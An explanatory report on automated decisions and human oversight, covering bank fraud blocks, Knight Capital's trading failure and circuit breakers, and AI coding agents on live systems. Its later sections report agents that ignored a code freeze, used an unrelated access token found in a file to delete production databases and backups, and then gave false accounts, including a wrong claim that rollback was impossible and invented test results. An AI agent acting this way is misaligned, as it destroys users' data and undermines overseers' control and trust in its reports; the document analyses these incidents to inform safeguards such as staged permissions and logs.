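When money laundering is suspected, however, the EU regulation forbids banks and their employees to tell customers that the bank is assessing their transactions for suspicion, that it has sent or will send a report to the authorities, or that an analysis may be under way. There is good reason for this, since a launderer who hears of a report can move the money before the police act. But the rule also keeps innocent customers uninformed. A man who sold his car for €8,000 in cash could clear up the matter with a receipt if he knew that one was needed. The bank may still ask him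 where the money came from as part of its routine checks, as long as its staff don't reveal the suspicion.

Secrecy also makes appeals much less useful, and letting an outsider see the evidence can partly solve this. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5363640*, an investigator said that Zempler, which provides business accounts, did not have to tell a customer why it had restricted and closed the account, but should give the ombudsman evidence to support its actions. The investigator upheld the complaint, but by then the customer had been unable to use the account for a 90-day notice period. This kind of check can establish that a bank was wrong, though it may come too late to prevent the harm.

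### One mistake repeated at many banks

A customer whom one bank wrongly rejects can normally try another, but shared databases can remove that option. British firms use a database run by Cifas to warn each other about suspected fraud, and a firm that checks it sees any marker against an applicant's name. Which? explains that the marker does not appear on the person's credit report, so people may apply several times without knowing about it, and each rejection can damage their credit score. They must request their data from Cifas to find the marker, and to remove it they must complain to the firm that recorded it, then to Cifas and finally to the ombudsman.

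Banks that buy the same software can also repeat each other's mistakes, even without sharing a blacklist. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 1 per cent of honest applicants. If their errors were independent, all five would reject only one honest applicant in 10 billion. If they used the same model and the same data, they would all reject the same one in 100. Real banks fall in between, because they add their own rules to the software. The supplier BioCatch draws on data from nine British institutions and more than 100 million accounts, though the nine do not necessarily reach the same decisions.

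A wrong decision also does much more harm to a person when it affects their dealings with every bank. Someone without a bank account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. If that harm comes to £5,000 and the marker prevents a fraud loss of £500, the formula gives a threshold of 91 per cent. A level of suspicion that justifies delaying one payment is therefore far too low to justify warning every bank in the country.

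Sharing intelligence makes it harder for a fraudster caught by one bank to move to the next. UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025 and disrupted 12,438 money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. UK Finance credits the records with savings of £4.9 million, or about £5 per record. The benefit could be larger if sharing also deterred fraudsters from trying, but £5 is small compared with the harm of a false record.

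The EU regulation allows the warnings but restricts their use. A bank in an information-sharing partnership may not rely solely on information from other members, and must assess it before using it in a decision about a customer. Members may share AI-generated information only if the process had adequate human oversight. These rules would help someone whom another bank had flagged by mistake if the second bank looked for its own evidence rather than just confirming that the marker existed.

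### New rules on human intervention and notice

Article 76(5) of the same regulation will allow banks to use automated processes and AI but require "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to check a customer more or less thoroughly. The same requirement will cover decisions to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction for someone without an ongoing relationship with the bank. Customers will be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion. The regulation applies to banks from 10 July 2027.

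Article 76 does not mention individual payments by existing customers or temporary freezes, so it would not have helped the woman whose bank stopped her £900 deposit. Article 22 of the GDPR might have, since the Dutch authority treated even Uber's temporary suspensions as decisions under that article. The exception for suspicion reports is also likely to matter most to the customers who know least about what they are suspected of.

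Britain has instead strengthened its notice rules. For contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require a bank ending an open-ended contract to give 90 days' notice and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand. The bank must also explain how to complain and any right to go to the ombudsman. For older contracts, the minimum notice is two months, and the main rule adds no duty to give reasons.

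None of this applies if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect a link with serious crime, or if it cannot complete the required identity checks. Many of the customers in the FCA's figures probably fall under one of these exceptions. The regulations also cover ending a contract, not access to the money in the meantime, so a bank can give full notice on an account it has already blocked, as Zempler did. They do not require a person to make the decision.

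### Whether fraud victims need the software to decide alone

Fraud victims would suffer if every block had to wait for an employee. Some could not afford the loss, and even a full refund takes time. The ombudsman received 31,300 complaints about fraud and scams in 2025 (MoneyAge, *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025*), about eight times the number it received about account closures and restrictions in 2023–24.

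Speed is a good reason to let software block a payment first, but the block becomes harder to justify the longer it goes without review. Suppose a wrong block costs the bank a flat £5 and the customer £2 an hour. If the fraud would cost £500, a one-hour block is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 1.4 per cent, but a two-day block requires a probability of almost 17 per cent. A bank that puts the probability at 5 per cent should therefore block the payment at once and have someone review it that day.

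Reviewing the 5,795 blocks in the earlier example at 20 minutes each, including a call to the customer, would take about 1,930 hours and cost about £58,000 at £30 an hour. If quick review cut the average harm to a wrongly blocked customer from £95 to £15, it would save customers about £400,000. Reviewers would also release some fraudulent payments by mistake, each costing £500, but they would have to release more than 680 of the 800 fraudulent payments before review cost more than it saved. These amounts are invented, and a real bank would need to measure its own. Scammers also coach victims to tell the bank that everything is fine, so a short call will not always reveal the scam.

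People can also catch frauds that would be hard for software to detect. UK Finance reports that in April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 went to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. An employee called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in a van and arrested them. The scheme that trains branch staff to call the police in such cases prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025. That is far less than the £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud that banks stopped, but the scheme stopped payments that customers were trying to make themselves.

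A bank can often protect victims by holding a suspicious payment without cutting the customer off from the rest of the account. In *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2022), the CFPB objected that the bank had frozen whole accounts "when lesser restraints were available". The resulting order bars Wells Fargo from freezing an account when a milder step, such as holding a single item, would prevent further fraud, according to *What we can learn from the CFPB's record $3.7 billion judgment* by the consultancy Klaros. Klaros also notes that Bank of America's order prohibits freezes based solely on an automated fraud filter.

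The Bank of America case also shows that automatic decisions do not always favour fraud victims. Its filter screened claims from people who had reported that someone had stolen from them. Some were presumably lying, but the filter rejected tens of thousands of valid claims in California and then cut many of those claimants off from their remaining money.

Some blocks do not need an employee's attention. In *DRN 6133980*, a case involving Santander, Singh saw no evidence that a block had done the customer any real harm, because the customer had bought a meal at a different business. Software often cannot determine how much a payment matters to the person making it. But Bank of America had issued its cards specifically for unemployment benefits, so it knew before freezing any accounts that the cardholders were out of work.

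## Trading controls that act too fast for human review

On a stock exchange, faulty software can run up ruinous losses while employees are still looking for the fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and European regulators therefore require firms to let software reject dangerous orders without waiting for a person. Knight Capital, an American broker, lacked adequate controls of this kind and lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012.

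### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the regulator's case against the firm, traces the failure to Power Peg, a SMARS feature Knight had stopped using in 2003.

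1. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program. It left Power Peg on its servers without testing whether the feature still worked.
2. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
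3. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it.
4. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
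5. After the opening, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer counted shares and so kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.
6. While trying to repair the live system, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

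Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it. It raised no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The unwanted positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, to a total of about $6.65 billion. If Knight had linked even a $100 million limit to SMARS, the software would have stopped trading after about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, the firm would have lost about $7 million by then.

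The case also supports human checks, provided they come early enough. The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for handling the emails could have prevented the failure. The first email arrived almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Once trading began, staff made things worse with an improvised repair, and Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

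Knight's trades also changed the prices other traders got, some for the worse and some for the better. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Outsiders can therefore lose money when nobody halts trading, as well as when someone halts it unnecessarily.

### What the market access rule requires

Knight should already have had automatic limits, because the SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why the controls must work before an order reaches the market. If a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and staff take two minutes to notice, it will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

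The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject two kinds of order:

- Orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders. For example, an employee might enter an order for 2,000 shares at $2 as one for 2 shares at $2,000.

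Some commenters on the proposal worried that the duplicate check would produce false positives, since a customer may deliberately place the same order twice. The SEC kept the check but told brokers to consider each customer's trading patterns and order history when setting it. The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to prevent errors, so brokers choose the exact limits.

People remain responsible for the controls. The broker must keep its financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control" and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a defective certificate, which confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC,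 2013). Its trading losses were about 38 times as large and were probably the stronger warning to other brokers.

Brokers still make similar mistakes, according to the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which supervises American brokers. Some exempt certain types of order from their price checks. Knight's price cap similarly did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Other brokers raise a customer's limit temporarily without making sure it goes back down, or rely on a supplier's controls without understanding how they work.

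A "hard" block rejects an order outright, while a "soft" block holds it until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA describes it as effective practice for employees to record why they released an order and for a supervisor to check those reasons. A soft block lets the software act at once and still lets a person review the order before it reaches the market, but the customer bears the cost if the price moves during the delay.

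The EU's rules are more specific about who must approve changes. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a person designated by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must record who made and who approved every material change. It must also set limits on orders and positions before using an algorithm, test its systems each year at twice their recent peak volume, and have senior management approve an annual validation report. Authorising the change might not have saved Knight, because a technician can still miss a server afterwards.

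EU firms must also use price collars, which automatically block or cancel orders outside set price limits, according to *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet* in the FIX Trading Community's standard for trading messages.

### Kill switches and trading halts

The EU regulation also requires a kill switch, a means of immediately cancelling any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, considers this essential when an algorithm does not behave as expected. An employee can decide when to use the switch. It cannot undo completed trades. Besides cancelling orders, Knight would have needed to stop SMARS from sending new ones, and it would still have held the shares it had already bought.

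If a broker's controls fail, exchanges can halt trading. American exchanges developed limits for individual stocks after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and soon recovered. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how these limits work. Software averages the prices of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for others. A large company's stock averaging $25.00 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best bid to buy rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that limit, or trading in the stock pauses.

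| | What triggers it | What happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual stock, daytime | Orders remain at the price limit for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock pauses automatically | Five minutes |
| Whole market | The S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% from the previous close | All trading halts automatically | At least 15 minutes |
| Whole market | The index falls 20% | All trading halts automatically | The rest of the day |
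| Individual stock, overnight | The listing exchange judges a halt necessary | Staff halt trading in that stock | The rest of the night |

The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the market-wide limits. After a 7 or 13 per cent fall, specialist traders help to reopen the exchange's stocks through auctions. They can do so manually if conditions require it, so people may control how trading restarts after software has stopped it. Certain member firms must take part in an industry-wide test of the market-wide halt at least once a year, and the exchange offered one on 11 April 2026, according to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

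In August 2026 the SEC approved price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which exchanges expect to introduce on 6 December, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). For most stocks, trading venues must prevent trades more than about 20 per cent away from recent prices, but reaching that limit does not automatically pause trading. Letting the exchange decide whether to halt trading seems sensible, because few people trade at night and a halt lasts until the session ends, so a mistaken one could keep investors from trading for hours instead of minutes.

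The EU has also been revising its standards for automatic trading halts, often called circuit breakers. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025) describes a new legal mandate on circuit breakers. PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers* reports that ESMA's revised standards give trading venues more detailed guidance on calibrating them.

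### Automatic shutdown in a chemical plant

Chemical plants use automatic shutdowns for similar reasons. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 10 bar and its vessel can safely hold 16. When the pressure reaches 13 bar, a separate safety system closes the feed valve and opens a vent to a treatment unit. If a runaway reaction raises the pressure by 1 bar a second, the system has three seconds to act. An operator could hardly read the alarm, identify the cause and reach the right valve in that time.

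Engineers can fit springs that move the valves to their safe positions if the power fails, so that a power failure shuts the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected.

A false shutdown may ruin a batch of chemicals and delay deliveries. To make this less likely, engineers often install three pressure sensors and set the plant to shut down only when at least two show excessive pressure. If each sensor independently had a 1 per cent chance of a false high reading, the chance of at least two false readings at once would be about 0.03 per cent. The system would also still work if one sensor failed to detect a real rise. Using three sensors does little to help, though, if they all connect to the same pipe and it is blocked.

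Knight had the information for a similar cross-check. Another part of its order system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but SMARS never received that record. A control comparing the orders that entered SMARS with those that left it could have caught the fault.

### When a false halt costs outsiders money

Trading halts and plant shutdowns can reasonably take effect without a person reviewing each case if the harm would develop faster than people can react, the action is narrow and tested, stopping leaves the system in a safe state, the effects are mostly reversible, and people have reviewed the rule in advance. All five conditions must also hold when the halt turns out to be unnecessary.

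Suppose a company whose shares trade at $25 announces bad news. The price soon falls to the lower limit of $23.75, and trading pauses for five minutes. The pause is a false positive because the market is working properly. Without it, a pension fund could have sold 100,000 shares at $23.50. After the pause, the fund gets only $23 a share, so it loses $50,000 to the buyer.

As with blocked payments, the need for speed justifies only a short stop without review. In 2025, American stocks reached their price limits 97,195 times, but the 15-second wait before a pause meant that only 10,763 of these events led to one. The five-minute pause gives traders time to read the news.

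A narrow action limits how many people a mistake can hurt. The pause affects one stock, so the fund can still trade everything else. It also depends only on prices, which software can measure, whereas Michigan's fraud findings depended on what claimants had intended. Knight's attempted repair was neither narrow nor tested, and an AI agent that could make open-ended changes to a live system would not meet this condition either. Testing can show that the pause works when prices reach the limit, but not that the limit is in the right place.

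Whether stopping is safe depends on who is affected. A fund still owns its shares after a five-minute trading halt, and the delay rarely matters to it. A halt for the rest of the day could matter a great deal if the fund needed the money that afternoon. During a market-wide halt, the NYSE also stops options trading, so investors do not face an open options market while the stock market is closed. By contrast, losing access to their accounts was never safe for people who lived on the unemployment benefits that Bank of America froze.

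When trading resumes, the fund can sell, but it does not get its $50,000 back, so "mostly reversible" should mean that the people affected recover most of what they had, as well as that the system returns to normal. The fund loses about 2 per cent of the value of its sale, and on another day a similar pause may save it from selling at a price distorted by someone else's faulty software. That makes the risk easier to accept than it would be for an investor whom the halt bankrupted.

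Reviewing the rule in advance is useful only if reviewers consider how it could fail. Knight's first assessment of its controls mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after mistakenly trading on test data, but its response focused on preventing that exact mistake. An annual review like this can provide as little real scrutiny as a case review in which an employee just presses "approve".

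Outsiders also need a chance to object to the rule, since they cannot object to each halt before it happens. The SEC published the overnight plan for comment two months before approving it, but received no comments. Few of the people who might lose money in a halt are likely to follow such notices, so regulators need to look for these losses themselves.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee concluded that its 2025 figures gave no reason to change the daytime price bands. Its report gives the number of pauses but does not estimate how many were unnecessary or how much they cost investors. The exchanges could start by checking whether prices after each pause kept moving in the same direction or returned to their earlier level, and whether there had been any news. This would give reviewers some evidence about whether the bands are too narrow, though it would not identify every unnecessary pause.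 The exchanges already plan to study the first phase of overnight trading before proposing permanent rules, and could collect the same evidence there.

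## AI agents that change live computer systems

An exchange's price bands can only pause trading in a stock. Some companies now give far wider powers over their computer systems to AI agents, language models connected to software that lets them read files and run commands. In July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted live databases. The data was recovered both times, but in the second case car-rental firms had to serve customers on a Saturday without their booking records.

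### What an agent does when something breaks

Suppose an online shop slows down at 3 a.m. while an agent is on duty.

1. Several alerts arrive: the database's disk is 96 per cent full, payments are slow and some customers cannot log in. The agent has to judge whether these have one cause. As *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test of such agents, points out, real problems show up as noisy signals and nobody supplies a description of the incident.
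2. The agent reads the logs and the list of recent changes. It finds that software released the previous evening is filling the disk with error messages.
3. It compares possible repairs, such as enlarging the disk, deleting old files or returning to the earlier version, and judges which is safe.
4. It runs the commands, using whatever access its credentials give it.
5. It checks whether the alerts have stopped and, if they haven't, tries something else.

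A fixed control could do part of an agent's work. For example, an engineer might write a rule that deletes temporary files more than a week old when the disk is 90 per cent full. The engineer can test this rule thoroughly because it can never delete anything else. Nobody lists an agent's possible actions beforehand. It can combine any commands that its credentials allow, so the credentials set the limit on what it can do.

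*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) treats agents as a kind of control system. A controller that has to handle more situations must be more complex, which makes its behavior harder for people to predict. An agent can deal with faults that engineers did not foresee, which also means that they cannot test all its responses.

### Replit and the code freeze

The best-documented accidents come from programming work, where agents use the same kinds of access. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit, a platform whose agent builds apps from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. It still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over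 1,190 companies.

SaaStr explains that, at the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customer data. An agent that could change test data could therefore also delete real data. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's access permissions did not enforce it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes, and that Lemkin seemed to have taken the agent's word for it.

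Lemkin blamed a tool that "ignores all orders". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, largely accepted this and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to its current documentation, Replit lets the agent edit the development database, but publishing the app applies any structural changes, including deleted tables and columns, to the live database. If the agent carelessly deletes a table or column and the user publishes without checking, customers' data can still be lost.

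### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* what happened on 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

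The agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. A single command took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway eventually recovered the missing data, Crane confirmed in a 27 April post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

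Crane blamed Cursor, whose agent had broken its own written safety rules, and Railway, which deleted live data without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company's interface had carried out a correctly authenticated request, as it would have for any script. Crane wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to choose, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

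### Amazon's disputed outage

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused an interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to WIXX's summary of the newspaper's report, engineers allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was then unavailable for 13 hours.

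Amazon attributes the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused it. The company received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. In its statement, Amazon has not disputed that Kiro made the change. The two accounts are therefore compatible, because an engineer's role may have had too much access and the agent may have used it destructively.

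### How far human error explains these accidents

Much of Amazon's defence is true. Narrower access would have prevented all three accidents, whatever the agents did. Companies also made such mistakes long before they used AI agents. At Knight Capital, for example, a technician failed to update one server.

Access that is safe for a script may be dangerous for an agent. A script written to manage PocketOS's web addresses could have used Crane's token for years without deleting anything, because it had no command to do so. The agent searched for a credential and used it for a new purpose. Anyone who gives an agent access to a computer also gives it, in effect, every password and token stored there. Amazon is right that a person could have run the same command, but a person asked to fix a login problem in a test system would have been much less likely to do so.

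"Human error" also covers mistakes by very different people. Replit itself had put test and live data in one database, so Lemkin didn't misconfigure anything. In the PocketOS case, the customer stored a powerful token that the supplier had made easy to create by accident. User carelessness doesn't fully explain either incident.

The label often hides a faulty procedure too. McCoy's *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service* cites an Uptime Institute survey in which nearly 40 per cent of organisations had suffered a major outage through human error in the past three years. In 85 per cent of those incidents, staff had not followed the procedure or the procedure was flawed. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that it also saw the problem as more than one engineer's mistake.

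Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. To test that, Amazon would have to compare failures per thousand changes made by agents and by people with the same access, but its statement doesn't include either figure.

Agents do not cause every outage. Hochstein's *Incidents in the news* (2026) lists nine large failures within a week in November 2026, at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple among others. The known causes were familiar, such as a new router, a software bug or a faulty update.

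### How much companies let agents do, and what they gain

Good figures on how many companies let agents change live systems without approval are hard to find. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes one team in which three developers had switched off the approval of individual commands because the requests interrupted their work. Their computers also held credentials for live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in live systems, but these were temporary tables the developers had meant to replace, so the company lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as security incidents. Although a single team can't show how common this is, the case shows how a company can run a serious risk for some time without an accident that reveals it.

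Collections of incidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out the work that went well. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on 695 incidents from two public databases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) finds that 75.1 per cent of the failures it studied disrupted a system and 31.1 per cent destroyed data. These percentages give some indication of how coding agents fail, but they don't measure how often.

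The main gain is speed. The developers' agents worked faster without approvals, and an online shop's agent can begin a repair at 3 a.m., before an engineer is awake. Agents are already fairly good at repairing single faults. *SRE-Marathon* cites an earlier test in which the best agents repaired up to 78.5 per cent of isolated incidents. Its own test adds overlapping faults and keeps running, and the best agent scored 41.3 out of 100. The two tests use different scales, so the gap between the scores means little, but a low score on the more realistic test is a reason for caution. Models released since September may do better.

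*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports better results from agents with tighter limits in a very large computer network. Every plan went through fixed safety checks before the agents carried it out, and the system automatically reversed a small percentage of the changes. No action affected more of the network than predicted.

Whether an agent's speed is worth the risk depends heavily on how severe its worst accident would be. Suppose an agent handles 100 faults a year and ends each one half an hour sooner than an engineer would, saving 50 hours of disruption. One deletion that leaves customers without their data for three days causes 72 hours of disruption, so the agent saves time overall only if such accidents happen less often than about once every 17 months. If the company could undo the deletion within an hour, the agent would still save time overall with several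 deletions a year.

### Permissions in stages

A written instruction is a weak limit on an agent because the agent can lose it. Withholding a permission avoids this problem. OpenClaw, an AI agent, deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta who had told it to wait for approval. She attributed this to the agent losing the instruction when it summarised its conversation history, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026).

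Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, therefore argue that the model should only propose actions, while separate software decides what it may do. They recommend three levels of control, which the online shop could apply like this:

| Risk | Action by the shop's agent | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Read the logs, or restart one of ten web servers | The agent acts alone |
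| Medium | Return to the previous version of the software | An employee sees the evidence and confirms |
| High | Delete a database | Someone verifies the request through a separate channel |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives five criteria the shop could use to place an action in the table: how serious its consequences are, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, how easily people can verify it, and how exposed it is to attackers. Deleting a database has serious consequences, is hard to reverse, and is rarely urgent. The shop's full disk needs attention within minutes, but the agent can enlarge it without deleting anything. The need for speed, which justified automatic payment blocks and trading halts, rarely justifies running the most destructive commands without human review.

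Reading and changing a system should also require different permissions. *AOI* (2026) criticises existing agents for combining the two tasks and proposes giving each to a separate agent. An agent that only investigates faults could then work without credentials to change anything.

Some companies may want to widen an agent's permissions as it proves reliable. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes doing this with an error budget. If a company wants 99.5 per cent of an agent's 2,000 monthly changes to be right, the budget is ten bad changes a month. While most of the budget remains, the agent may make more changes without human review. As errors use it up, more changes go to human review.

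A simple error budget works for frequent, minor errors but badly for rare disasters, because a deleted database would use up no more of it than a needless restart. Even after 1,000 changes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. And 1,000 safe restarts are almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a deletion.

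Requiring a person to approve commands has limits too. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the path to a user's home directory wrong and deleted the directory. Someone asked to approve that command would have had to spot the wrong path in a line of code. Employees who face hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them or switch them off, as the three developers did.

Permissions should also limit repeated repairs. Boris Tane, a software engineer whom Hochstein discusses, wants agents to respond to alerts first and call a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases but fears an outage that the agent's failed repairs make worse, leaving staff to untangle both the original fault and the agent's changes. Knight's employees similarly made things worse with their own improvised repair. A company could reduce the danger by withdrawing the agent's right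 to make changes after, say, two failed attempts.

### Undo periods and backups

Railway's 48-hour delay lets a customer reverse a deletion ordered by an agent, a script or a person, but only if the customer notices in time. Crane noticed within minutes because the whole service had failed. If an agent deletes an archive on Friday afternoon and nobody opens it until Monday, the 48 hours will have passed. An undo feature also can't help once an agent has sent an email or exposed a password. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and found leaked secrets in 17 per cent of them.

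Once an undo period has ended, backups are the last protection, if the agent's credentials cannot reach them. PocketOS's recent backups were on the volume and were lost with it, which left only the three-month-old copy. Railway also keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of disaster, but customers cannot see them.

A backup restores only the data that existed when it was made, so a company that makes daily copies can still lose almost a day of bookings. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 confused a developer's live database with the test one and destroyed it, and that the backups restored only part of the data. Among the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the outcome was known, 23 per cent ended in total data loss and another 17 per cent in partial loss. Companies need to practise restoring their backups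 to find out whether they work before they need them.

Even fully restoring lost data doesn't make up for the time without it. The rental firms needed their records that Saturday but didn't get them back until later. They had never dealt with Cursor and could not have checked Crane's tokens, so their best protection would have been to keep their own copy of the next few days' bookings.

### Action logs

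A log records what an agent did, when, and with which credentials. After an accident, it can help staff find the damage and establish who or what caused it, but it cannot prevent the accident. Kasneci and Kasneci also want the log to record the evidence the agent used for each action and the rule that permitted it.

Logs are more reliable than an agent's own account of an incident. After both database deletions, the agents produced long confessions, which journalists and the users quoted widely. A model generates a confession afterwards in reply to a question, and the text may not describe what led to the command. Replit's agent apologised for the deletion but was wrong about the rollback. In 11 per cent of the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent gave a false account of events, for example by inventing test results.

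How much a log reveals depends on how the agent acts. If the agent deletes emails through a dedicated tool, the log can list each deletion and show whether the user had approved it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* explains that if the agent uses a general command line instead, the log may show only that it ran an unapproved command, not which emails it deleted.

Without a public log, outsiders may be unable to tell whether an AI agent was involved in an incident. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of a reality show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, but no AI involvement (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a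 Swedish reality TV series*). TV4's investigation is the better evidence because Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous, but the broadcaster could settle the matter by publishing the log entry that shows which account deleted the files.

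## Whether human review improves automated decisions

When automated decisions go wrong, organisations and regulators often respond by requiring a person to check them. Amazon did so after its outage, and the EU's Platform Work Directive does so for suspended workers. The usual argument for such review has four premises:

1. Reviewers notice when the software is wrong.
2. They can tell which of its decisions to overrule.
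3. They are free to overrule them.
4. They have enough time for each case.

Researchers have tested these premises mostly in medicine, hiring and the courts, so their figures may not apply exactly to a bank's fraud team.

### Noticing errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can affect even experts. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms from 40 cases alongside an AI's suggestions, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

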